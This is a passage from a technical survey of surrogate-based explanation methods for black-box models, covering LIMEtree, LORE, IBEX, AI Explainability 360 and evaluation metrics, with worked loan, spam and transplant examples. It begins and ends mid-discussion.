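A coefficient of −1.10 is the change in the surrogate's output per unit of the horizontal axis. Sokol and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that the linear coefficients "do not carry any particular meaning" because the surrogate used no interpretable representation. But the surrogate doesn't match the forest, so its slope isn't the forest's slope.

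The test covers only this hand-picked point and includes no fidelity scores. The black box also suits the tree surrogate, because a random forest consists of trees and so its boundaries also run parallel to the axes. A tree needs a staircase of many splits to follow a slanted boundary, while a line may need only two coefficients.

### LIMEtree: one tree for several classes

An explainee who wants to compare three classes normally gets three surrogates, and if these are trees, each may split on different units. LIMEtree, which Sokol and Flach first described in 2020 and revised in 2025, fits one regression tree for all the classes. Each leaf holds a probability for every explained class. The 2025 version by Sokol and Flach minimises

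$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{\sum_j \omega_j} \sum_j \omega_j \cdot \frac{1}{2} \sum_{c \in C} \bigl[f_c(z_j) - g_c(z'_j)\bigr]^2$$

where $\omega_j$ is the weight of copy $j$, $C$ is the set of explained classes, and $f_c$ and $g_c$ are the black box's and the tree's probabilities for class $c$. The factor of one half keeps the error between 0 and 1, and it drops out if there is only one class. The software keeps adding splits until the error falls below a level that the user has chosen.

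Sokol and Flach warn that the averaged probabilities in a leaf may add up to more than 1. Plain averages can't add up to more than 1, because the probabilities for each copy add up to at most 1.

In the main example, a network is given a photograph of a dog with a ball and labels it "tennis ball" with 99% probability, ahead of "golden retriever" and "Labrador retriever". The photograph is divided into eight segments. Covering the segment with the ball changes the label to "golden retriever", at 97%. A user can also ask what would produce that label with the ball still visible, and the tree shows that covering three other segments is enough, at 54%.

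Another query tests whether the network can still predict "tennis ball" when the software covers the ball segment. It can, if the software also covers one particular segment of the dog. This may be because neighbouring segments contain bits of the ball, or because the black patches themselves affect the prediction.

#### Two guarantees of fidelity

LIMEtree can guarantee an exact match with the black box in two ways. Both require a black box that always gives the same output for the same input, and a one-to-one representation, which rules out numerical ranges.

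For the weaker guarantee, the software takes the copy with the fewest deletions in each leaf, runs the black box on it and uses the output as the leaf's value. In the one-split tree for the two-word example, that copy is the full text in the leaf where A is present, so the leaf's value changes from 0.8 to 0.9. In the other leaf, it is the text with only B, so the value changes from 0.4 to 0.3.

The tree is now exact for those two texts, but its error on the other two has doubled from 0.1 to 0.2, and $R^2$ has fallen from 0.80 to 0.60. Sokol and Flach describe this exactness as full fidelity for rules and counterfactuals read from the tree, but it holds only for the copy that represents each leaf. For example, the rule "if A is present, the score is 0.9" also covers the text with only A, which scores 0.7.

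The stronger guarantee requires a complete tree, with a leaf for every combination of units. It matches the black box on every copy because it is a lookup table of the black box's outputs. Filling it takes 256 queries for eight segments and over a million for 20. Sokol and Flach argue that the tree's size need not burden users, since software can search it and show only a counterfactual or the answer to a what-if question. That is a sensible use of a large tree, but the guaranteed match still applies only to photographs with black patches, not to natural ones.

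#### Experiments and user study

Sokol and Flach compared LIMEtree with LIME on the three most probable classes of each input. For images, they blacked out segments and tested every combination. For tables, they drew 10,000 samples with mixup and used quartile ranges. LIME kept all its units. The table gives the average error, multiplied by 100.

| Data and black box | LIME | Plain tree | Tree with the weaker guarantee | Complete tree |
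|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, Inception v3 | 2.72 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet 56 | 6.91 | 2.17 | 2.78 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100, RepVGG | 2.42 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0 |
| Wine, logistic regression | 3.2 | 0.9 | 58.0 | 0.8 |
| Forest cover types, neural network | 6.2 | 0.7 | 35.1 | 0.7 |

The plain trees had between about a ninth and a third of LIME's error. On tabular data, the step that provides the weaker guarantee does severe damage because many different records share each vector, and the step replaces the average output for all of them with the output for just one.

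Sokol and Flach report that the plain tree beats LIME at two thirds of its complexity. However, they measure a tree's complexity by its depth relative to the number of units, and LIME's by its share of non-zero coefficients, which makes the tree look simpler than it is. With eight segments, a tree at that limit has five levels and up to 32 leaves with three probabilities each, or up to 96 numbers, compared with 27 for three linear surrogates. The results show that a tree can be much more faithful than a linear surrogate, but not that it is simpler.

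Readers in a pilot study noticed the difference between LIME explanations and a tree. Eight unpaid volunteers, six with a background in machine learning, saw pictures of three objects, such as a cat, a dog and a ball. They received either six LIME explanations or a single tree, and later the other kind. For each explainer, they answered six questions about how the presence of one object affected the network's confidence in another.

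The volunteers answered 25% more questions correctly with the tree. Yet they all rated LIME easy or very easy to use, and rated extracting explanations from the tree by hand difficult or very difficult. Sokol and Flach suggest that people misread LIME's output and were overconfident, but eight people are too few to establish that. The pictures also had only three segments, so even a complete tree would have had eight leaves.

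### Rules with counterfactuals

A reader who finds a whole tree too difficult may need only one path through it. *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) introduced LORE, which uses a tree as an intermediate step and shows the explainee only rules:

1. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines candidates and keeps the best, searches for copies close to the input. It looks both for copies with the same result as the input and for copies with a different one.
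2. LORE fits a decision tree to these copies.
3. It follows the input's path through the tree and turns the conditions along that path into a rule.
4. It looks for paths to another result that would require the fewest changes, and turns them into counterfactual rules.

Suppose the lender's model has refused an applicant who earns 32,000 and owes 15,000. The rule might be "if income is up to 40,000 and debts are over 10,000, refuse". The counterfactual rules might be "if income is over 40,000, accept" and "if debts are up to 10,000, accept". LORE would leave out a path that required both changes, because either change alone is enough. The thresholds come from the tree, so LORE doesn't need to divide features into quartiles.

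A counterfactual rule covers a whole region, so it gives the applicant more choice than a single example would. But it is exact only for the tree, so the black box might still refuse someone who earns 41,000. A lender can check a particular change with one query before recommending it, whereas checking the whole rule would take many. Unlike coefficients, rules list conditions without showing how much each one contributes.

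Trees can be unstable too. If a second run generates a slightly different neighbourhood, the tree may start with a different split, which can change every rule below it. A later version of LORE therefore generates several neighbourhoods, fits a tree to each and merges the trees into one before extracting rules. This works like averaging repeated measurements, but it requires more queries. The later version also extends LORE, which was originally limited to tables and two classes, to images, text and more than two classes.

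The later version also lets users declare that some features can't change. Fixing age, for example, prevents the method from advising a 22-year-old applicant to be 31. An auditor should leave such constraints off, because a counterfactual like "sex = female: accept" is direct evidence of the discrimination captured in the surrogate, even though it is useless to the applicant.

### A surrogate that software keeps and updates

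All the explainers described so far discard their surrogate after one explanation. If a loan officer, an applicant and an auditor each ask about the same model, they may get three surrogates that disagree. *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping one surrogate for as long as the model is in use and correcting it whenever it conflicts with a new observation.

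Müller and colleagues base their surrogate on constructive empiricism, Bas van Fraassen's view that a scientific theory has to agree with everything observed but need not be true about hidden causes. Similarly, the surrogate has to match the black box on every recorded input but is not claimed to show how the black box produces its outputs. A complete package has five parts: the record of observations, a definition of the permitted kind of surrogate, procedures for building and updating it, the current surrogate, and documentation that would let an outsider audit and maintain it. Separate programs, which Müller and colleagues call interfaces, query the package for particular explanations.

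Their working example, CoBoT, stores rules as boxes, meaning ranges on a few features with one class per box. For each new input, it proceeds as follows:

1. It records the black box's class and runs LIME on the input.
2. It picks the features with the highest positive LIME scores, up to three.
3. It looks among the boxes defined on exactly those features for one that contains the input and has the right class.
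4. If there is none, it stretches an existing box or creates a new one. If the input falls in a box of the wrong class, it dissolves that box and reassigns its contents.
5. If two inputs have identical values on the chosen features but different classes, it allows one more feature per rule and rebuilds everything from the record.

Müller and colleagues tested CoBoT on a neural network that sorts abalone, a kind of shellfish, into three classes from seven measurements. After 4,177 observations, the surrogate consisted of only 20 boxes on 16 combinations of features, and 187 observations (4.5%) had required an update. The surrogate matched the network on every recorded input, as the procedure ensures. The low update rate is more informative because it shows that the existing boxes fitted most new inputs.

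However, the features that LIME ranked highest were often enough to determine the class. The 20 boxes cover 16 combinations of features, so at least 12 combinations have a single box and therefore a single class. LIME had also computed its scores for the class that the network had already chosen. Müller and colleagues used 5,000 samples per LIME explanation, so building the record took about 21 million runs of the network. Any instability in LIME's ranking also affects the record, because another run of LIME could assign the same abalone to a different box.

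The small number of boxes also limits the answers to "why A and not B?" questions. The interface answers these by searching for the nearest box of another class on the same features, but no such box exists for at least 12 of the 16 combinations.

Unlike one-off explanations, however, a record lets an auditor trace each rule to the observations behind it and see when it changed. Two applicants can also receive explanations from the same set of rules. But the lender has to store the inputs, protect their privacy and decide who may update the surrogate. Müller and colleagues also assume that the black box never changes. If the lender retrains it, the old inputs can be reused, but the network has to reclassify them and LIME has to rescore them before a new surrogate can replace the old one.

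## IBEX: from a user's request to an explanation

IBEX ("Interactive Black-box Explanations") lets users describe who they are and what they want, then sets up the sampling and explanation generation to match. A refused loan applicant, for example, may want to know what to change but is unlikely to ask for a particular sampler or surrogate. Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer developed IBEX at Inria, the French national research institute for computer science. *A Multi-layered Approach for Interactive Black-box Explanations* (2020) presents it as a proof of concept and argues that an interactive system has to be generic enough to handle many kinds of question from people with different levels of expertise.

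### A general description of explainers

One program can answer such different questions only if it can assemble different explainers from common parts. Henin and Le Métayer (2019), in *Towards a Generic Framework for Black-box Explanation Methods (Extended Version)*, divided explainers into two parts, Sampling and Generation, and expressed existing methods in those terms. Their slides for Etalab's *Atelier AMI IA 2 #3* (2020), a workshop that the French government's open-data office held for public bodies, give the notation with a spam filter as the example:

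- $F: X \to Y$ is the black box, here the filter.
- $X$ is the set of all possible inputs, here every possible email.
- $Y$ is the set of outputs, here "spam" and "not spam".
- $D$ is a data set that represents the population, such as a collection of real emails.
- $E$ is the scope of the explanation. For a local explanation, it is the single input $x_e$. For a global one, it is the whole of $D$.

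Sampling uses the scope and the population to create inputs $s_1, \dots, s_N$. Generation then turns the pairs $(s_j, F(s_j))$ into an explanation. Several explainers fit this description:

| Explainer | Scope | Sampling | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | One input | Switches units off at random | Fits a weighted sparse linear model |
| SLISE | One input | Takes the records in $D$ as they are | Fits a linear model that matches as many records as possible |
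| LORE | One input | Searches for nearby copies with a genetic algorithm | Fits a tree and reads rules from it |
| Partial dependence | The population | Gives everyone the same value of one feature | Averages the outputs for each value |
| TREPAN | The population | Draws artificial inputs from the features' distributions | Grows a decision tree |

The scope can also lie between these extremes. *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, 2017) introduced BETA, an explainer that imitates a classifier with a few compact sets of rules, each for a well-defined region of the inputs. Users can specify which regions interest them. For example, a lender could ask only about self-employed applicants, which amounts to setting $E$ to part of $D$.

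IBEX still requires the recoding that bLIMEy treats as a separate module. In Henin and Le Métayer's example, this recoding happens in both Sampling and Generation.

### Four emails and two explanations

In the example, the filter has marked a one-line greeting from Henin as spam. With only this email, the sampler can do little more than delete parts of it, such as the signature. If it also has a population of real emails, it can replace the signature with ones from those emails. It creates three copies this way, each with the original greeting and someone else's name at the end.

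| Signature | Characters | Filter's output | One rule | Two rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clément Henin, PhD student at Inria | 35 | Spam | Spam | Spam |
| Alan Turing | 11 | Not spam | Not spam | Not spam |
| Claude Shannon | 14 | Not spam | Not spam | Not spam |
| frank rosenblatt | 16 | Spam | Not spam | Spam |

Generation fits a rule-based model to the four outputs. The simpler of two candidates has one rule, which labels an email spam if its signature has more than 20 characters. The other adds a second rule, which labels an email spam if its signature has no capital letters. The slides compare the candidates on simplicity, meaning the number of rules, and on fidelity. One rule matches the filter on three of the four emails, or 75%, and two rules match it on all four. The user or the system must then decide whether the extra 25 percentage points are worth a second rule.

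However, this trade-off depends on the cut-off of 20. A single rule that labels an email spam if its signature has more than 15 characters also matches all four outputs. It is as simple as the first candidate and as faithful as the second, but it gives a different reason for the last email. Running the filter on the same greeting signed "Frank Rosenblatt" would help to decide between this rule and the two-rule model. The two-rule model predicts "not spam" because the signature now has capitals and is under 20 characters, while the 15-character rule predicts "spam".

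Four samples are too few to rely on, and the slides use them only to illustrate the method. More samples of the same kind still couldn't show whether the filter treats signatures the same way in other emails, because every copy has the same greeting.

The rules also depend on units that a programmer has to define in advance. The sampler must detect where a signature begins, and the generator must measure its length and check for capitals. LIME, with words as its units, could give weight to "PhD" or "Inria" but couldn't produce a rule about length.

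### Stating a need instead of a method

The top layer of a request to IBEX is the context, which has three settings:

| Setting | Options |
|---|---|
| Focus | Local or global |
| Profile | Technical expert, domain expert, auditor or lay user |
| Objective | Improve the model, trust it, challenge it or take action |

These make 32 possible contexts. Below them are the technical settings for Sampling and Generation. IBEX accepts requests at different levels of abstraction, so people can choose one that suits their expertise and the effort they want to make.

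The workshop used the question of why a car is red to show why context matters. The car is red because it reflects light with a wavelength of 655 nanometres, because someone painted it red, and because nobody painted it blue. All three answers are true, but a physicist and a car dealer would probably want different ones. The organisers also listed five questions to ask about any explanation: why, for whom, what, when and how. IBEX's objective, profile and focus correspond to the first three. The system works out how to explain, but the context has no setting for when to explain, such as before an application or after a refusal.

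The slides don't include the rules by which IBEX turns a context into technical settings. For a lender's model, a reasonable translation might look like this:

| Person and profile | Focus and objective | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant, lay user | Local, take action | The smallest cut in debts that would change the decision |
| Loan officer, domain expert | Local, trust | A few coefficients, with the surrogate's $R^2$ |
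| Auditor | Global, challenge | The average score with everyone recorded as male, and then as female |
| Developer, technical expert | Global, improve | A decision tree that imitates the model on the whole data set |

The explanation in each row needs different samples. The applicant's requires a sampler that crosses the boundary between refusal and acceptance, while the auditor's requires data on the whole population. So a system that changed only the wording for each profile would fail some of these users.

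In *A Multi-layered Approach for Tailored Black-Box Explanations*, Henin and Le Métayer (2021) set two of IBEX's thresholds to 10 and 50 in a footnote, without saying what the thresholds measure. They also say that their profiles simplify earlier classifications of explainees for practical reasons. AI Explainability 360 makes a similar simplification with its "personas".

### Needs and explanations in heart transplants

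The 2021 paper illustrates IBEX with two case studies. Henin also worked with the Agence de la biomédecine, the French agency that allocates donor hearts, on an algorithm that shows how varied users' needs can be. According to a worksheet that Etalab gave the workshop's participants, the waiting list has about 800 candidates a year and about 500 of them receive a heart. The algorithm's offer is automatic and irrevocable, although a doctor can refuse it for a patient. The worksheet lists what people want from an explanation:

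| Objective | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Understand the system | Doctors, especially interns and young doctors |
| Adapt patients' care to it | Transplant doctors |
| Find faults and improve it | The agency and transplant doctors |
| Contest a decision | Nobody, because the system allowed no challenges |
| Manipulate it | Some doctors and patients |

Doctors appear in four of the five rows, so knowing that someone is a domain expert isn't enough to tell what they need. This supports IBEX's design, in which users specify a profile and an objective separately. But the rows also show a problem with the objective "take action". An explanation of how to adapt a patient's care may also show a doctor which entries would move that patient up the list. IBEX can't distinguish these uses because both users would make the same request.

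Henin and three members of the agency describe the score and an analysis of it in Réveillère (2023), *Journée sur les algorithmes d'aide à la décision publique*. The algorithm starts from a candidate's risk of dying on the waiting list. It adjusts that risk for the age difference between donor and recipient and for the transport time between hospitals, then filters the offers by blood group, body size and the risk that the transplant will fail.

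The analysis first measured how much each component affects the ranking. For candidates on the list between January 2018 and December 2020, it calculated the difference in average points between those ranked first and all the others, in standard deviations. Medical urgency mattered most, followed by the match between donor and recipient, geography and the risk of failure.

The second part was a global explanation by partial dependence. To get the average score for women, for example, the analysts recorded every candidate as female and averaged the resulting scores. Sex, blood group and the reason for the transplant made little difference to the average score. Children scored much higher than adults, as the designers intended when they chose the age-matching rules.

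Réveillère presents this graph as an assessment of fair access to transplants, but it shows only whether the average score changes when the recorded sex alone changes. Women might still receive fewer offers if, for instance, they passed the body-size filter less often. An auditor who asked a system like IBEX for a global explanation of the effect of sex could get the same graph and mistake it for proof of equal access.

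### Who decides which explanation suits whom

IBEX users don't have to choose how an explanation is generated, which most of them couldn't do well. A loan applicant doesn't need to know that a tree gives counterfactuals more easily than a linear surrogate does. The designers make this choice in advance for every profile, and a user who sees only the result can't tell what the alternatives would have shown. If the translation gave lay users the simplest rules, Henin would learn that the filter penalizes long signatures, while an auditor with the same question would also learn that capital letters matter.

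The designers may also have an interest in which explanations users receive. A lender that built such a system could give applicants advice about their debts and show explanations that mention sex only to auditors. The layers offer some protection if users can see and change the technical settings chosen for them. Applicants would probably need help from a consumer organisation to do this.

It is also unclear whether people do better with the explanations that IBEX selects. The abstracts of the 2020 and 2021 papers mention illustrative case studies but no user tests. Researchers could test this by giving some refused loan applicants the explanation IBEX selects and others one chosen at random, then asking both groups which changes would get them the loan. They could check the answers by running the black box on the changed applications.

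A later system, *ProfileXAI* (2025), chooses among LIME, SHAP and Anchors (which looks for conditions sufficient for a prediction) by comparing their scores on fixed metrics for each input. The choice therefore depends less on the designers' opinion of a profile, but they still choose the metrics.

### From explaining decisions to contesting them

One of IBEX's objectives is "challenge", and people wanted to challenge automated decisions long before LIME existed. The law professor Noé Wagener recalls in Réveillère that from 1978 to 2004 French law gave everyone the right to know and contest the reasoning behind automated processing whose results affected them. In 1986 the data-protection authority used this right to demand that two local authorities publish the scales they used for welfare and social housing. Unlike a surrogate, a published scale gives applicants a rule that the authority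 has committed itself to.

Henin lists a 2020 workshop paper on challenging decisions based on machine learning, followed by two journal articles with Le Métayer on contesting and justifying algorithmic decisions. An explanation describes how the output depends on the input, whereas a justification argues that the decision is right by some norm. "The model refuses people who owe more than 10,000" may be an accurate explanation even if the limit makes no sense. To justify the refusal, the lender would have to show that it follows from a policy, such as lending only to people likely to repay.

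Henin and Le Métayer's tool, Algocate, generates evidence for and against a decision. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, consider the idea sound but hard to put into practice, because an organisation has to write all its norms in formal logic and rank the strength of the arguments. Suppose a lender wants to accept people who have never missed a payment and refuse people whose debts exceed half their income. It would have to state in advance which norm takes priority when an applicant meets both conditions.

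Freiesleben and colleagues also argue that explanations from LIME, Anchors and counterfactual methods give applicants weak grounds for overturning a decision. In one of their examples, LIME indicates that asking for a larger loan would raise the chance of approval, which seems backwards. Suppose the lender accepts applicants whose estimated probability of repayment is above 0.80, and the model's estimate for an applicant is 0.60 for a loan of 10,000 and 0.62 for 12,000. If larger loans are never easier to repay, at least one estimate must be wrong. But the true probability could be 0.61 for both loans, in which case the refusal was correct.

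A counterfactual has a similar weakness. If the model refuses one applicant and accepts an almost identical one who should be treated the same way, one of the decisions is wrong, but the counterfactual doesn't show which one.

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that should lead a decision maker to reverse a decision by its own standards:

- **Conflicting models.** Other models with equally good support reach a different decision about the same person.
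- **Incorrect data.** The lender has recorded debts of 15,000, for example, when the applicant owes 5,000, and the correct figure would change the decision.
- **Overruling evidence.** The lender has ignored a fact about the applicant that would change the decision, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job.

Access to the black box helps most with incorrect data. Once the applicant has found the mistake, running the model once with the corrected debts shows whether it affected the decision. This requires no surrogate, but the applicant must first be able to see the data the lender holds. The other two kinds of evidence require information from outside the model, so IBEX could not produce them by changing its sampler or its rules.

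## AI Explainability 360: one library, many kinds of explanation

AI Explainability 360, which IBM Research released as open-source software in August 2019, lets its users, usually data scientists, choose an explanation method and gives them a guide to the options, whereas IBEX chooses for them. The methods differ far more than the variants of LIME that bLIMEy can assemble. Their explanations include similar past cases, changes that would reverse a decision, and short rules that can replace the black box.

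### A tree for choosing, classes for programming

The guide is a taxonomy that Arya and colleagues drew as a small decision tree. The user answers a series of questions:

1. Is one fixed explanation enough, or does the explainee want to ask follow-up questions?
2. Is the explanation about a data set or a model?
3. If it is about a model, should it be local or global?
4. Can the model provide its own explanation, or does it need a separate post-hoc method?
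5. Should a local post-hoc explanation consist of features or samples (similar cases)? Should a global one be a surrogate or a visualisation?

In 2019, the toolkit had no methods for three branches: interactive explanations, descriptions of a data set's distribution, and visualisations of a whole model.

The tree narrows the choice but can leave several methods on the same branch. LIME, SHAP and CEM (the Contrastive Explanations Method) are all on the branch for local, post-hoc explanations based on features. When Arya and colleagues later worked with a financial institution's data scientists, two of the team's questions called for different methods from this branch. LIME and SHAP could show which features drove a decision, while CEM could show which small change would alter it.

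The code follows a second scheme, which groups explainers into Python classes by where they fit in the modelling pipeline and what the programmer has to supply.

| Class | What the programmer supplies | Explainers |
|---|---|---|
| Data | A data set | ProtoDash, DIP-VAE |
| Directly interpretable | Labelled data | BRCG, GLRM, TED |
| Local, black-box | The model's prediction function | LIME, SHAP |
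| Local, white-box | The model's internals, such as its loss function | CEM |
| Global, white-box | The model's internals and its data | ProfWeight |

CEM and LIME are therefore on the same branch of the tree but belong to different classes. A bank can run either on its own model, but an outside auditor who can only query the model can't run CEM.

The common interface specifies little. The base class for directly interpretable explainers requires a function for fitting and one for explaining, but each can take any arguments, and the explanation can have any form. BRCG returns rules and CEM returns altered inputs, so a programmer who swaps one for the other has to rewrite the code that reads the output.

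LIME and SHAP joined the original eight methods in version 0.2.0, according to Trusted-AI's *Releases*, the version history on the project's code repository. IBM wrapped the code that the methods' authors maintain, so LIME's representation, sampler and surrogate came as a single unit. A user can change the settings that LIME offers but can't replace its sampler with mixup, as bLIMEy allows. The wrapped version also keeps LIME's known faults, such as the random incomes it draws within a range.

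Version 0.3.0 added TSLIME, which alters a time series in ways suited to such data and fits a linear surrogate to the results. IBM's library provides TSLIME as another complete explainer, whereas a programmer using bLIMEy could build it by changing the representation and the sampler.

### Similar cases for the loan officer

Arya and colleagues illustrate the taxonomy with a bank that wants to keep its complex process for loan decisions. Three types of explainee, which they call personas, want to understand the same model.

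The first is a loan officer who wants to check the model's recommendation to approve an applicant, Alice. The tree leads to local post-hoc explanations by samples, and so to ProtoDash. ProtoDash selects a few past applicants as prototypes and gives each a weight. The toolkit then scores how closely each of Alice's features matches a prototype's:

$$\theta_j = \exp\!\left(-\frac{|x_j - x'_j|}{\sigma_j}\right)$$

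Here $x_j$ is Alice's value for feature $j$, $x'_j$ is the prototype's value and $\sigma_j$ is the feature's standard deviation. Identical values score 1, and values one standard deviation apart score 0.37.

In the toolkit's web demonstration, an officer considering a customer called Robert sees past customers including James, Danielle and Franklin, all of whom defaulted. James has a similarity of 0.69 to Robert, but Danielle and Franklin have only 0.11 each. Franklin was using 85% of his available revolving credit, compared with Robert's 21%. An officer who reads only the names and outcomes could easily give the two weak matches too much weight.

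The formula also doesn't involve the model. If Alice and a prototype are the same age, age scores 1 even if the model doesn't use age. The scores show why two people count as similar, which may not be why the model treats them alike.

If past officers wrote down their reasons, the bank could use TED (Teaching Explanations for Decisions) instead. TED learns from applications, decisions and reasons, then predicts a decision and a reason for each new applicant. Data sets with written reasons are rare, so IBM's team made an artificial one about employees at risk of leaving. It has 10,000 entries, and 25 rules determine the prediction and reason for each. TED's explanations use words an officer knows, such as "not being paid competitively" in the employee data. However, if an officer always wrote "insufficient income" when the real reason was the applicant's address, TED would learn to do the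 same.

### Contrasts for the applicant

The second persona is Bob, who wants to know why the bank refused him and what he could change. The tree leads to CEM, which looks for two things:

- A **pertinent positive** is a minimal set of feature values, none exceeding Bob's own, that is enough for the model to give the same result.
- A **pertinent negative** is a minimal addition or increase that would change the result.

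For example, debts of 12,000 might be enough for a refusal even if Bob's other entries were at their minimal values, and an income of 42,000 instead of 32,000 might lead to approval. By this definition, a pertinent negative can't be a reduction in Bob's debts, unless the data use a measure that rises as debts fall, such as unused credit.

CEM originally returned only the altered inputs. The toolkit adds a score for how much each feature changed, which for pertinent negatives is

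$$\theta_j^{\text{PN}} = 1 - \exp\!\left(-\frac{|x_j - x_j^{\text{PN}}|}{\sigma_j}\right)$$

where $x_j^{\text{PN}}$ is the feature's value in the pertinent negative. If incomes have a standard deviation of 10,000, the extra 10,000 scores 0.63. A feature that stays the same scores 0. This does not mean that the model ignores it, only that this particular route to approval leaves it alone.

The Nearest Neighbor Contrastive Explainer, an alternative in version 0.3.0, needs only the model's predictions. It searches a data set for the closest record that gets a different result from the model. It measures closeness with an autoencoder, a network that compresses records into a shorter form. Because the result is a real record, its combination of values is realistic. But the closest approved applicant may differ from Bob in ways he can't change, such as being nine years older.

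### A simpler model for the executive

The third persona is an executive who wants assurance that the model's recommendations are reasonable in most cases. The tree leads to a global surrogate, and Arya and colleagues suggest ProfWeight. ProfWeight uses an accurate neural network to weight each training example for a simple model, such as a decision tree. Retraining the simple model with these weights usually makes it more accurate.

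The executive, however, needs fidelity more than accuracy. ProfWeight helps the tree predict who will repay, so the tree could become more accurate while still disagreeing with the bank's model about many applicants. TREPAN's tree for DNA promoters had the same weakness. Arya and colleagues also suggest training a rule learner on the model's predictions so that it imitates the model, which suits the executive better.

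That rule learner is BRCG (Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation). It produces rules such as "refuse if income is under 40,000 and debts are over 10,000, or if the applicant has missed a payment". Each part between the "or"s is a clause. BRCG chooses clauses to minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in P} \xi_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in Z}\sum_{k \in K_i} w_k + \sum_k (\lambda_0 + \lambda_1 m_k)\,w_k$$

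where $n$ is the number of training cases and $w_k$ is 1 if the rule includes clause $k$. $P$ is the set of refused applicants, and $\xi_i$ is 1 if the rule misses applicant $i$. $Z$ is the set of accepted applicants, and $K_i$ is the set of clauses that applicant $i$ meets, so someone wrongly caught by two clauses counts twice. The last sum charges each clause a fixed cost $\lambda_0$ plus $\lambda_1$ for each of its $m_k$ conditions.

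Suppose there are 1,000 applicants and the penalties per clause and per condition are both 0.001. A clause with two conditions adds a penalty of 0.003 and each error adds 0.001, so the clause is worth adding only if it removes more than three errors.

There are far too many possible clauses to try them all. BRCG instead works as follows:

1. It starts with a few clauses and solves an easier version of the problem, in which the rule can include fractions of clauses.
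2. It searches for a missing clause that would improve the solution.
3. It adds the clause and repeats both steps until it finds no more.
4. It picks whole clauses from those it has collected.

The published algorithm uses an integer programming solver such as CPLEX in steps 2 and 4, and the cost of such solvers puts many users off. The toolkit's "light" version replaces the solver with a beam search, which builds clauses one condition at a time and keeps only the best few candidates at each stage. If the beam search finds no useful clause, one may still exist, whereas a solver that runs to completion without finding one proves that none exists. On 15 data sets, the light version generally had a worse trade-off between accuracy and simplicity than the original, but a better one than earlier rule learners.

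In the web demonstration, a data scientist replaces the executive and receives another directly interpretable model, GLRM (Generalized Linear Rule Models), which adds up weighted rules. Arya and colleagues found that a model with tens of rules takes effort to read, so they added plots that combine all the rules about a single feature. Rules that involve several features remain separate, so the user still has to read them one by one.

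### What the developers report

In 2021, Arya and colleagues described several uses of the toolkit's methods, including three with numerical results. The evidence comes from the toolkit's own developers, and only one of the three results concerns post-hoc explanations of a model in use.

| Method | Result | What people received |
|---|---|---|
| CEM | Experts judged about 80% of explanations reasonable, against 40% for an earlier approach | Post-hoc explanations of single predictions |
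| ProfWeight | 1.3% more wafers within specification | A more accurate decision tree |
| BRCG | 72% accuracy, against about 74% for the best model | A model of two rules |

The CEM result comes from the IT division of a large corporation, where a language model sorted customer complaints into a few hundred categories with almost 95% accuracy. Experts there examined explanations of the model's mistakes from CEM and from the earlier approach, which resembled LIME. They said that CEM's explanations showed most of the mistakes to be acceptable, a finding they had reason to welcome because the system was their own. Arya and colleagues don't say how many complaints or experts the study involved, or whether the experts knew which method had produced each explanation. An explanation can also seem reasonable to experts without being true of the model.

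The wafers come from a semiconductor manufacturer that was using a model to estimate chip quality during etching. ProfWeight improved a decision tree's performance by about 13%. The tree pointed to certain pressures, acid concentrations and the time since the last cleaning. Engineers then controlled some of these more tightly and output improved, which is stronger evidence than an opinion. But the account mentions no comparison with wafers made at the same time under the old controls, so something else could have contributed to the improvement.

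The two-rule credit model won first place for its score in an empirical evaluation by FICO, the American credit-scoring company. FICO showed data scientists the explanations without the model's predictions and asked them to predict the output. Accuracy counted for 70% of the score and speed for 30%. This directly tests whether people understand a model, and a very short model clearly has an advantage. FICO didn't publish the scores, so the size of that advantage is unknown.

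The wafer and credit results support using simple models where they are accurate enough. They don't show that explaining a black box with a surrogate would have been as useful to the engineers or data scientists.

### Two metrics and the meaning of "absent"

The toolkit includes two metrics for local explanations that give features scores. Neither can assess BRCG's rules or compare them with ProtoDash's past cases.

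The first, faithfulness, measures whether the features with the highest scores also affect the model most. The software replaces one feature with a base value, which the user supplies to represent "no information". It records the model's probability for the original class, restores the feature and moves on to the next. If $\theta$ is the list of importances, $p$ the list of probabilities and $\rho$ Pearson's correlation, the metric is

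$$\phi = -\rho(\theta, p)$$

The minus sign is there because removing an important feature should leave a low probability. A score of 1 is the best possible. Suppose an explanation of a refusal gives these importances:

| Feature | Importance | Probability of refusal after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Debts | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Income | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Years in work | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The average importance is 0.3 and the average probability is 0.6. Using the differences from these averages,

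$$\phi = -\frac{(0.2)(0) + (0)(-0.2) + (-0.2)(0.2)}{\sqrt{0.08}\,\sqrt{0.08}} = 0.5$$

The explanation scores below 1 because it ranks debts above income, although removing income has the larger effect. Swapping their importances would raise the score to 1.

Some errors don't affect correlation. Subtracting 0.3 from every importance gives 0.2, 0 and −0.2, and the score is still 0.5, even though income now appears irrelevant and years in work appears to be evidence against refusal.

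AIX360's *Metrics* documentation describes the metric as "incrementally removing" features, which suggests that earlier ones stay removed, but the version in the 2019 paper restores each feature before removing the next. Anyone who reimplements the metric from the documentation may get different scores.

The second metric, monotonicity, starts with every feature at its base value. It then restores the features with positive scores, from the least to the most important, and returns "true" if the probability keeps rising.

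The two metrics can disagree. Suppose the importances are as in the table, but the probability of refusal is 0.4 with debts removed, 0.6 with income removed and 0.8 with years in work removed. Faithfulness is then 1. If the probability is 0.5 with only years in work restored, adding income lowers it to 0.4, the value without debts, so the explanation fails the monotonicity test. Income raises the probability of refusal only in combination with debts, and a single score for income can't show that.

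Both metrics depend on the base values. Zero works for the pixels of a greyscale image if black means blank, but an income of zero is far from "no information". Suppose a model's probability of refusal is

$$0.6 + 0.02 \times \text{debts} - 0.01 \times \text{income}$$

with both amounts in thousands. An applicant with debts of 15,000 and an income of 32,000 has a probability of 0.58. An explanation gives debts an importance of 0.3 and income 0.1.

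| Base values | Debts removed | Income removed | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
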